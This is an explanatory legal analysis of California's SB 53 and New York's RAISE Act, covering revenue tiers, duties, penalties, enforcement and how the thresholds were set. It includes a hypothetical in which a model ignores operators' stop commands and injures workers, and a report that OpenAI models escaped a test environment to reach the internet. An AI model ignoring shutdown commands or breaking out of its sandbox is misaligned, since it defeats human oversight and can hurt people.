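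A minority investor is harder to place. Take a lab with $200 million in revenue, and a cloud provider with $100 billion in revenue that holds 30% of the lab's votes. The provider would have control under California's 25% rule and wouldn't under its 35% rule. On the more likely test, the other facts decide:

- If the founders hold the remaining 70%, choose the directors and set the budget, the provider probably doesn't control the lab. The lab is in the lower tier.
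- If hundreds of small shareholders hold the remaining 70%, and the provider chooses the chief executive and approves the budget, it probably does. The lab is in the upper tier.

Courts have long looked at this kind of evidence. In a 1912 case that Laster describes, the US Supreme Court found that the Union Pacific railroad controlled another company while holding 37.5%, and later 46%, of its stock. The court also considered that Union Pacific had bought the stock to gain control and that its president had become president of the other company.

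Many labs also depend on an investor for their computing, but that alone probably doesn't count as control, however much power it gives the investor in practice. Under section 31038 of California's Financial Code, control can come from a contract, but not from an ordinary commercial contract for goods or for services other than management. A contract that let the investor decide which models the lab trains could count as control.

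Adding up the revenues of sister companies can give a higher total than consolidated accounts, which treat a group as a single company. Suppose one person controls a lab and a social network. The lab earns $350 million, including $150 million from the network, and the network earns $280 million from advertisers. The two revenues add up to $630 million, but consolidated accounts would show $480 million because they would leave out the $150 million that the network paid the lab.

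The consolidated figure, which excludes payments within the group, seems the better reading. "Gross" might suggest that nothing should be deducted, but "collectively" suggests treating the group as one unit, and payments between its members don't give the group more resources. Such payments can be large. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that much of the revenue of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came from his other businesses.

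A foreign parent's revenue counts in the same way as an American parent's. The laws don't specify an exchange rate, which could matter to a group with revenue of €460 million. That is $496.8 million at an average rate for the year of $1.08 to the euro, but $506 million at a year-end rate of $1.10. Accountants normally convert revenue at rates from the period in which the company earned it, so the first figure is easier to defend.

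The RAISE Act's definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that a government isn't a person and so can't be an affiliate. If a foreign government owns a lab, then, its tax revenue wouldn't count toward the lab's total. Oddly, the sales of an oil company owned by the same government probably would, because the oil company is a person under common control with the lab.

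### SpaceX and xAI

On 2 February 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, which trains the Grok models and had bought the social network X in March 2025. The deal raises the question of whether a buyer's revenue from the year before it acquires a lab counts toward the revenue test.

The answer makes no practical difference for xAI. Its own revenue in 2025 was $3.2 billion, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) put the revenue of the unit that contains xAI and X at $818 million for the first three months of 2026, already enough to make xAI a large frontier developer in 2027.

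Suppose instead that the lab had earned only $80 million in 2025, and that a rocket company with $15 billion in revenue and no previous connection to the lab bought it on 2 February 2026. There are two ways to read the definition.

On one reading, the test combines last year's revenue for the lab and its current affiliates, so the lab enters the upper tier on the day of the purchase. On the other, the test covers only companies that were affiliates last year. The lab and the rocket company were not affiliated in 2025, so they didn't "collectively" have any revenue that year, and the lab stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2027.

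The second reading has some grammatical support, since "had" is in the past tense and its subject is the developer together with its affiliates. But the first reading fits the rest of the text better, because the definition of an affiliate is in the present tense (a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another) and "in the preceding calendar year" modifies the revenue. The first reading also fits SB 53's stated purpose for the upper tier, which is to cover well-resourced developers, since a lab has its new owner's resources from the day the deal closes. On this reading, a lab that a large group sells to a small buyer would leave the upper tier on the day of the sale, unless its own revenue or the buyer's kept it there.

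No court has had to choose between the two readings, and a court wouldn't need to for the actual SpaceX deal, even if xAI had earned nothing. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, recast the company's past accounts to include xAI and X "because these transactions were between entities under common control". Accounting rules and state law may define control differently, but Musk's power over SpaceX is hard to dispute. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts his share of the votes at 85.1%.

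If Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI in 2025, they were already affiliates that year. SpaceX's revenue would then count on either reading, and would have counted in January 2026, before the merger. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) puts the companies' combined 2025 revenue at $18.67 billion, or roughly $15.5 billion without xAI. The merger probably did not change xAI's position under SB 53.

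Buying an unrelated company can also make a developer's published accounts a less reliable guide to its tier. A buyer normally includes the acquired company's revenue only from the date of purchase. Suppose a lab with $350 million in revenue in 2026 bought a software company on 1 October. The software company's revenue for the year was $200 million, including $50 million after the purchase. The lab's accounts would show $400 million. But if the test adds up the full 2026 revenue of the lab and its current affiliates, the total is $550 million, and the lab is in the upper tier in 2027.

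### Who can check

Companies listed on an American stock exchange publish audited accounts, so anyone can see whether a listed developer's revenue is above $500 million. A private company usually doesn't have to publish its revenue, so outsiders mostly have to rely on press reports and on the run rates that companies choose to announce, which project annual revenue from a shorter period rather than measure a calendar year's actual revenue. SpaceX's figures for 2025 became public only when it prepared to list its shares, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect.

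California has no register of large frontier developers, and a company that considers itself too small to qualify doesn't have to tell the state. The first public sign of a company's tier is whether it publishes a risk framework. If it doesn't publish one, the Attorney General would need to obtain its accounts, probably through an investigation or a lawsuit, to find out whether it was required to.

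New York will have somewhat more information, because its AI office registers upper-tier developers. A company on the office's public list accepts that it is above the threshold, but one that isn't listed could be below the threshold or could have failed to comply. The statute requires registrants to disclose details of their ownership and doesn't mention revenue, though the office decides what else the form must contain. The office would learn more by asking unregistered frontier developers for their revenue, which its power to write rules for further reporting may allow.

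The office could use the same power to settle some of the open questions about the test. It could define control or specify which accounts to use, as long as the rule was consistent with the statute. No California agency can do this, so those questions will remain open there until a court or the legislature answers them.

EconoTimes reports that the first registrations are due on 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. Whether a company must register depends on its revenue for 2026, which ends the night before. A lab that expects about $500 million in revenue that year will have to register based on an estimate or risk missing the deadline.

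### Splitting a company or timing its revenue

A lab can't escape the upper tier by splitting into subsidiaries, because the test combines their revenue. Suppose a lab with $800 million in revenue puts its researchers in one company and its sales staff in another. If the same founder controls both, the research company is still in the upper tier.

A more complete separation might work. The lab could give the shares in the sales company to its own shareholders, so that thousands of people owned both companies and nobody controlled either. If the sales company kept half of the $800 million and paid the rest to the research company for the use of its models, the research company would have revenue of $400 million and be in the lower tier, unless the contract between the two companies amounted to control.

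New York could still argue that the two companies were acting in concert and were therefore a single developer with all the revenue. In either state, the lab would have to give up authority over its own sales, and few companies would do that to avoid publishing a risk framework.

The timing of revenue is easier to manipulate. A lab that has earned $490 million by mid-December and expects another $15 million could give its customers two free weeks of service, or delay the work on a large contract until January. Either could keep the lab in the lower tier for one more year. Sending invoices late wouldn't help, because under ordinary accounting a company records revenue when it provides the service.

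Contracts delayed until January count toward the next year's revenue, so a lab that is still growing will almost certainly cross the revenue threshold that year. A lab with steady revenue of around $500 million could delay contracts every December, and if it were private, outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

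## What each tier must do, and who can be fined

A company's tier determines which duties it owes. The table lists each duty and where it appears in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act. California section numbers refer to the Business and Professions Code unless marked "Labor".

| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
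| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Seven items | Seven items plus risk summaries | § 22757.12(c) | § 1421(3) |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | § 22757.13(c)(1): 15 days | § 1422(3)(a): 72 hours |
| Disclose an imminent danger to life within 24 hours | Yes | Yes | § 22757.13(c)(2) | § 1422(3)(b) |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about its own framework | § 22757.12(e) | § 1421(4) |
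| Protect whistleblowers | California only | California only | Labor § 1107.1(a)–(d) | None |
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | No | Yes | § 22757.12(a) | § 1421(1) |
| Review the framework every year | No | Yes | § 22757.12(b) | § 1421(2) |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes | § 22757.12(d) | § 1422(2) |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | California only | Labor § 1107.1(e) | None |
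| File a disclosure statement | No | New York only | None | § 1428(1)–(3) |
| Pay a share of the regulator's costs | No | New York only | None | § 1428(4) |
| *Civil penalty for violations* | *None* | *Yes* | *§ 22757.15* | *§ 1427* |

### What every frontier developer owes

The seven items in the basic transparency report are the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns danger, and all seven could fit on half a page or in a system card, the longer technical document that many labs publish with a model. The developer must publish the report before it releases the model or at the same time.

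A lab whose model had failed every safety test could therefore publish a complete report without mentioning the tests, but it couldn't lie about them. Both laws ban materially false or misleading claims by a frontier developer about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or its handling of those risks. The ban would cover interviews and sales presentations, because it isn't limited to official documents. It exempts statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A founder who sincerely tells a reporter that the model can't help anyone make a pathogen, without having tested it, would probably meet the good-faith condition but not the reasonableness one.

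An incident report is also short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The states differ mainly on the deadline. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident, while New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

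That wording makes it harder for a company to gain time by putting off a conclusion. Suppose engineers find logs that strongly suggest a model ignored a stop command before someone was hurt, and the company's review committee confirms this a week later. New York's deadline would probably fall three days after the engineers found the logs. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the committee confirmed it, which would put the deadline 22 days after the engineers found the logs.

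If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a fire department, within 24 hours. These agencies wouldn't normally receive the other incident reports. Each law makes its ordinary deadline "subject to" this rule but leaves unclear whether an early call to the police replaces the later report, so a careful developer would do both.

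Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out for New York. The agencies publish anonymized, combined information every year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Each agency can also designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own. A developer could then follow the federal rule, though it would have to send New York copies of its reports.

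Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't silence or punish such an employee for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The developer must also tell these employees about their rights, with a permanent workplace notice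 or in writing every year.

These rules would not cover a salesperson who overheard the same information. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would still protect the salesperson for reporting that the company had broken the law.

New York's rewritten act has no such chapter. Spangler reports that Attorney General Letitia James's office publicized a portal in September 2026 where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. The portal doesn't stop an employer from firing a worker who uses it. For that protection, the worker would have to rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which applies to employers generally and covers reports of illegal conduct and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

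### What only the upper tier owes

The main extra duty is the frontier AI framework, which has to cover ten subjects. Five of them concern the models:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations that the company then applies;
- how it reviews its assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside evaluators;
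- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight.

The other five cover which national, international and industry standards the company follows, how it secures unreleased model weights, how it responds to incidents, how it uses internal governance to put all this into practice, and when it updates the framework.

California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A sentence such as "we involve outside evaluators where appropriate" might meet California's requirement but not New York's. A company that serves both states will presumably write one framework that meets the stricter wording.

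Both laws let the company decide what these commitments say but require it to keep them. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, and it also gives companies a reason to make them vague. A company that promises outside tests before every release violates the law if it skips one, while a rival that promises only to consider such tests can probably skip them legally.

A company can withdraw a promise from its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Suppose a company drops its promise of outside tests on 1 June, releases an untested model on 3 June and publishes the change on 1 July. The company has met the 30-day deadline, but the state would have a good argument that the release violated the law. The law requires a company to comply with the same framework it publishes, and on 3 June the public version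 still promised the tests.

Upper-tier developers must also summarize in each transparency report the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under the framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. They can report that no outside evaluators took part if that is true and the framework didn't promise any.

These summaries appear only when a company deploys a model, and it may have used the model to write code or run experiments for months before that. For that period, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the company can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing, but New York requires its own office to agree to the change. Davis Wright Tremaine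 suggests that large developers consider negotiating a schedule with fewer summaries.

New York's public-records exemption cites the wrong section. It covers internal-use assessments made "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The drafters probably made the mistake when copying from California's law, which puts the duty in its equivalent of section 1421. A court would most likely read the exemption as the drafters intended, since section 1422 also requires the office to keep the summaries confidential, but a journalist who requested them could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

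In California, an upper-tier developer must also have an internal channel through which safety staff can report anonymously. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

### Registering in New York

According to Spangler, the first full-time employee of DIGIT, the office that runs the RAISE Act, is deputy director Marc Gilman, who previously headed compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Chip Dispatch reports that a new research centre at the State University of New York's Binghamton campus, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

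The portal that DIGIT opened on 10 November 2026 is for upper-tier developers only. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, its main address and New York offices, three contacts and certain owners. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

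A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only those who own 50% or more, and doesn't have to list former owners.

Anthropic moved from one rule to the other on 19 November, nine days after the portal opened, when its shares began trading, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In a statement filed on 18 November, Anthropic would have had to name all its past and present 5% owners, but in one filed in December it has to name only an owner of at least half the company, if there is one. If Anthropic had registered before the listing, the change would probably have been material, and the company would have had to replace a long list of owners with a short or empty one.

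If a private lab's founder owns 30%, a cloud provider owns 14% and two funds own 6% each, the lab has to name all four, plus a fund that sold an 8% stake three years ago. It no longer has to name anyone once it goes public.

The state loses less information through this difference than it seems to. Federal securities rules already require investors with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their holdings, so New York can find most of the same names in those disclosures. Investors who hold only non-voting shares could be missing from both the state and federal disclosures.

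The statute is less clear about a private lab with a publicly traded parent. The lab is private, which triggers the 5% rule, but its "ultimate parent" is publicly traded, which triggers the 50% rule. DIGIT decides what the form must contain, so it can resolve this by asking for the longer list.

Upper-tier developers also pay DIGIT's running costs in "pro rata shares", but the statute doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $5 million a year and only two companies registered, one with $60 billion in revenue and one with $600 million, each would pay $2.5 million under an equal split. If the shares were based on revenue, the smaller company would pay about $50,000.

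A company that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, can owe $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company in the upper tier. DIGIT can also collect any share of its costs that the company hasn't paid. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty as well, which is a larger risk for the company, because the disclosure statement is a document the act requires.

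This clause is also loosely worded, but it penalizes only the absence of a disclosure "required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. A lower-tier lab therefore has nothing to file, and neither does a bank that runs another company's model on its own servers in Manhattan. Read alone, the clause might cover the bank, because it applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that the act never defines.

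### The penalty clauses

Section 22757.15 in California and section 1427 in New York cover the same four failures by a large frontier developer:

- failing to publish or send a document that the law requires, or producing one that doesn't comply;
- making a statement that the law forbids;
- failing to report an incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, limits that the governor and legislature negotiated. Both states set the amount according to severity. In New York, $1 million is the most a court can impose for a first violation, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the state's fines as "starting at $1 million".

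Neither law defines what counts as one violation. If each release counts as one, an upper-tier developer that releases three models without the required risk summaries could owe $3 million in California and $7 million in New York (one penalty of $1 million and two of $3 million). The $10 million total is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The total would be much higher if each missing summary or each day without a report counted as a separate violation. New York's law also doesn't specify whether a "subsequent" violation has to come after a court has ruled on the first.

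Neither clause mentions frontier developers below the revenue threshold, although two of the four failures involve duties that fully apply to them: incident reports and truthful statements about catastrophic risk. A lower-tier lab that hides a fatal incident has broken the law in both states, but neither act lets the Attorney General seek a penalty.

The omission looks deliberate, because both laws switch carefully between "a frontier developer" and "a large frontier developer", sometimes within one subdivision. New York's negotiators also changed the amounts in the penalty clause but kept its limit to large developers.

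Companies could easily miss the gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary lists the penalties among the provisions that apply to all frontier developers, but puts the $1,000 daily penalty under the duties of large ones. A small lab that relied on the summary would believe it could owe millions for a late incident report.

### What could enforce the lower tier's duties

Of the lower-tier duties, only the whistleblower rules have their own enforcement method. If a lab punishes an employee for reporting, the employee can sue, and the court can award attorney's fees if the employee wins. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief early in the case, and an appeal doesn't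 suspend it.

Such a lawsuit concerns retaliation. If a safety engineer tells the Attorney General that her lab never published a transparency report, and the lab fires her, she can sue over the firing but can't use this section to make the lab publish the report. Protecting her makes the state more likely to learn of the violation, but the state needs some other law to act on it.

In California, that law would probably be the Unfair Competition Law. It prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, so prosecutors can use it to sue over violations of other statutes. Courts can order a company to stop the practice, and public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act expressly preserve remedies under existing law.

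A lower-tier lab would reply that the legislature decided to penalize only large developers, and that a prosecutor shouldn't undo that decision through a general statute. This objection has some force against a money penalty but less against a court order to publish the missing report, which would only make the lab do what SB 53 already requires.

California courts have allowed comparable suits. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the state Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain under the Unfair Competition Law for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, even though the criminal statute against such sales gave private parties no right to sue. In 2004, voters limited private suits under that law to people who had lost money or property, but the limit doesn't apply to the Attorney General.

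New York's Attorney General can similarly use section 63(12) of the Executive Law to ask a court to stop "repeated" or "persistent" illegality in business. The Attorney General would have an easier case against a lab that ignored its reporting duties for a year than against one that missed a single deadline. The RAISE Act rules out private lawsuits over violations.

False statements are the easiest lower-tier violation to pursue, since both states already prohibit deceptive business practices. If a small lab falsely told customers that independent experts had tested its model and found it safe, prosecutors could use those laws instead of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A missing transparency report is harder to pursue that way, because leaving out a model's release date or supported languages deceives few people.

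Private pressure may help enforce the law. A large customer, or a company buying the lab, can require the lab to promise in a contract that it obeys the law. A lab that expects to pass $500 million in revenue also has reason to build its reporting system early. Neither incentive does much to stop a struggling lab with no buyer from concealing an accident.

### The same release at two labs

Two hypothetical private labs have offices in California and New York. In 2026 the small lab earned $90 million and the large lab earned $4 billion. Each trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it on 1 March 2027.

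By January the large lab has registered in New York, listed its owners and published a framework. In it, the lab promises to have outside biologists test every model for its ability to help make weapons. The biologists find that the new model gives useful advice about a toxin, so the lab adds a filter and has them test the model again. The small lab once promised similar tests in a blog post, but it skips them to save three weeks.

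On release day both labs publish the seven basic items. The large lab adds that the biologists found a problem and that the filter passed the second test. The small lab's report doesn't mention testing, and it doesn't have to. If the small lab's old blog post is still online, the lab is probably misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, which violates both laws. If it took the post down before the release, it has likely complied with both.

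If the large lab had skipped its tests, it would have violated its framework and could owe up to $1 million in each state, even if it took down a blog post.

Now suppose the same accident happens with both models. A customer in New York uses the model to control pumps at a chemical plant. At 9 a.m. on Monday 10 May, the lab learns that the model kept the pumps running after operators told it to stop, and that escaping gas injured two workers. This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so both laws treat it as a critical safety incident, and the deadlines are the same whatever the lab's size:

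| Deadline | What the lab owes |
|---|---|
| 9 a.m., Tuesday 11 May | A warning to an appropriate authority, if gas is still escaping |
| 9 a.m., Thursday 13 May | A report to DIGIT in New York |
| Tuesday 25 May | A report to the Office of Emergency Services in California |

If neither lab reports the accident, the large one could owe up to a combined $2 million for a first violation in each state. The small one owes no penalty under either law, though a prosecutor could try to use more general statutes. The penalties differ even though the two workers at the small lab's customer are hurt just as badly and the state learns just as little about the model.

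A safety engineer in California could report either accident to the Attorney General with the same protection from retaliation. Only the large lab would also have to give her an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates.

### Alleged violations and enforcement so far

OpenAI has faced the most prominent accusations under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was over OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, the policy calls for special safeguards against it acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level of risk and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place.

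OpenAI replied that it was in compliance and that the Midas Project had misread the policy. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Disputes like this are likely under SB 53 because companies must comply with rules they wrote themselves. The law doesn't specify whose interpretation of an ambiguous framework prevails. Its good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misread its own promise could still be in violation, though a court could treat the violation as less severe and reduce the penalty. If courts accepted any plausible reading a company proposed, ambiguous promises would be very hard to enforce.

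The Midas Project made a broader accusation in September, alleging at least three violations during the year. By then OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this framework commits the company to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of these tiers.

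OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. OpenAI had published evaluations of the models under that framework, including a "critical" rating for Astra's cyber abilities. The Midas Project answered that the framework doesn't assess loss of control, so those evaluations can't replace the missing category.

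The accusation is stronger than the February one because it depends less on interpretation. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken a promise in its framework. If it assigned them privately, its transparency reports should have summarized the results. OpenAI's best defence is that its existing evaluations count as the assessments the newer framework requires. That may work for cyber offence and weapons, but it is hard to maintain for loss of control. OpenAI could be fined at most $3 million for three violations.

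In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident, in which its models had broken out of a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53's incident rules didn't cover the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considered this a mistake.

The harm requirement explains most of the gap, because a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. The deception category requires no injury, and it arguably covers a model that escapes during an ordinary skills test, since nobody designed the test to make it escape. Whether it does would depend on whether the model used deception or only exploited a software flaw, and on whether its conduct showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

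State officials turned to broader laws. In August, attorneys general warned OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes in the Hugging Face incident, named after a platform for sharing AI models (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

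California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit alleges public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety, according to ABC 10 News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accused OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

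Public nuisance and deception claims don't depend on a company's tier. Bonta could bring them against a lab with $90 million in revenue, or one that had never trained a frontier model. They also allow a court to order a company to change how it operates, whereas section 22757.15 provides only for monetary penalties. For harm on this scale, the older laws may matter more than SB 53's penalties for developers in both tiers.

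New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027. The Attorney General's AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) will lead enforcement. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit, which will also enforce state laws on chatbots and harmful intimate images. When the portal opened, a state spokesperson declined to give TechCrunch specifics about what the state would do to companies that failed to register, according to Chip Dispatch.

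## How California settled on $500 million

The compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations through two bills and a veto, but the financial test changed three times between 2024 and September 2025. Legislators set the current figure of $500 million only a week before the Assembly voted.

| Version | Financial test | Developer that meets only the compute test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Model cost more than $100 million to train | Not covered |
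| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | None | Fully covered |
| SB 53, 16 July 2025 | Developer's revenue above $100 million | Not covered |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 (now law) | Revenue of the developer and its affiliates above $500 million | Basic duties |

### From training cost to revenue

SB 1047 was Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt to regulate frontier models. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that the cost test was added later. Critics had pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold would eventually cover models far behind the frontier. With the cost test, the bill would stop covering a model once companies could train it for less than $100 million. At the rental price assumed earlier, $2 per chip per hour,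 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. At $1.40, they would cost about $97 million, and the bill would no longer cover the same model.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because of its scope. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote in his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. SB 53, which he signed a year later, imposes much lighter duties. It uses the same compute figure and adds a test of company size, so it does no more to address small, specialized models than SB 1047 did.

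After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group to advise on frontier models. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. The report found that training compute has clear strengths as a measure. There are fairly authoritative ways to calculate it, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and data centre operators may be able to check it. But the report advised against using compute alone. It was more critical of thresholds based on the developer, which it called "generally undesirable". Small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and a test of company size could miss them. Such a test could also catch a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI.

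SB 53 originally covered whistleblowers and the CalCompute cluster. On 8 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded it to cover any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the provisions would reach only a small number of well-resourced companies. A finding in the bill explained that no financial test was necessary because the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars".

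Eight days later the Assembly committee, with Wiener's agreement, deleted that finding and added a revenue threshold of $100 million. In its July analysis, the committee said it made the change "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups" and presented the new threshold as an answer to the working group's doubts about relying on compute. The working group's report is awkward support for the change, because it had also warned against this kind of threshold. Requiring developers to meet both the compute and revenue thresholds answers one of the report's two objections, since a furniture maker that is trying out AI won't have trained a frontier model. The other objection still applied, because under the July text a small company with a frontier model had no duties.

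The committee took its figure from Anthropic. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (7 July 2025) proposed disclosure rules for only the largest developers and gave as example thresholds annual revenue of around $100 million, or research and development or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Anthropic said it had discussed these figures internally and invited start-ups to comment. It isn't clear whether meeting either threshold would have been enough for the rules to apply or whether lawmakers were meant to choose one. The committee used the revenue figure but not the spending one, which led to most of the later argument about well-funded labs.

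### The September amendments

On 5 September Wiener raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and split developers into two tiers. The committee's September analysis lists the higher figure among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and says the tiers put stricter duties on better-resourced developers while keeping baseline duties for the rest.

The amendments answered industry's objections, but their effect depended on a lab's revenue. Among labs that had trained a frontier model, a lab with $2 billion in revenue was fully covered both before and after the amendments. A lab with $300 million went from full coverage to only the basic duties. The amendments also covered some companies for the first time, since a lab with $50 million had no duties under the July text but now had the basic ones.

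They also closed a loophole. The July test was based on the revenue of "the person" and didn't mention affiliates, so a lab with little revenue of its own could have stayed outside the bill even if a very rich company owned it.

Three other provisions disappeared in the same round:

- **Independent audits.** From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its own safety protocol, and also whether the protocol was clear enough for anyone to tell. The second task bears directly on disputes like the one between OpenAI and the Midas Project over an ambiguous policy.
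- **Models below the compute line.** In July, one model above 10^26 operations brought in the developer's other foundation models too, though the developer could exclude those that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how. On that text, a critical safety incident involving one of Anthropic's smaller Claude models would have required a report, provided the company had trained at least one model above the line.
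- **The Attorney General's power over the definition.** From 2027 the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation, within limits: the definition had to stay with well-resourced companies at the frontier. The Department of Technology now makes yearly recommendations to the legislature instead.

Wiener also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The changes came so late that the Senate's floor analysis of SB 53 still included a statement from his office describing the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's scope.

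### Who asked for which figure

The records trace the idea of a $100 million revenue threshold to Anthropic. They don't show who proposed $500 million, or why California chose that figure rather than, say, $250 million or $1 billion.

The opponents' letters suggest that the $500 million threshold did not come from them. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, complained about giving the Attorney General "unfettered" authority over the definition, and they got what they wanted on that point. But they opposed any test of company size. In their September letter, which the committee reprints, they object to the $500 million threshold and quote the working group's warning against developer-level measures. All three groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

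Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" in July. SB 53 had no such test, so the group may have been thinking of SB 1047. Anthropic welcomed the exemptions for smaller companies in its letter of support but didn't mention a figure.

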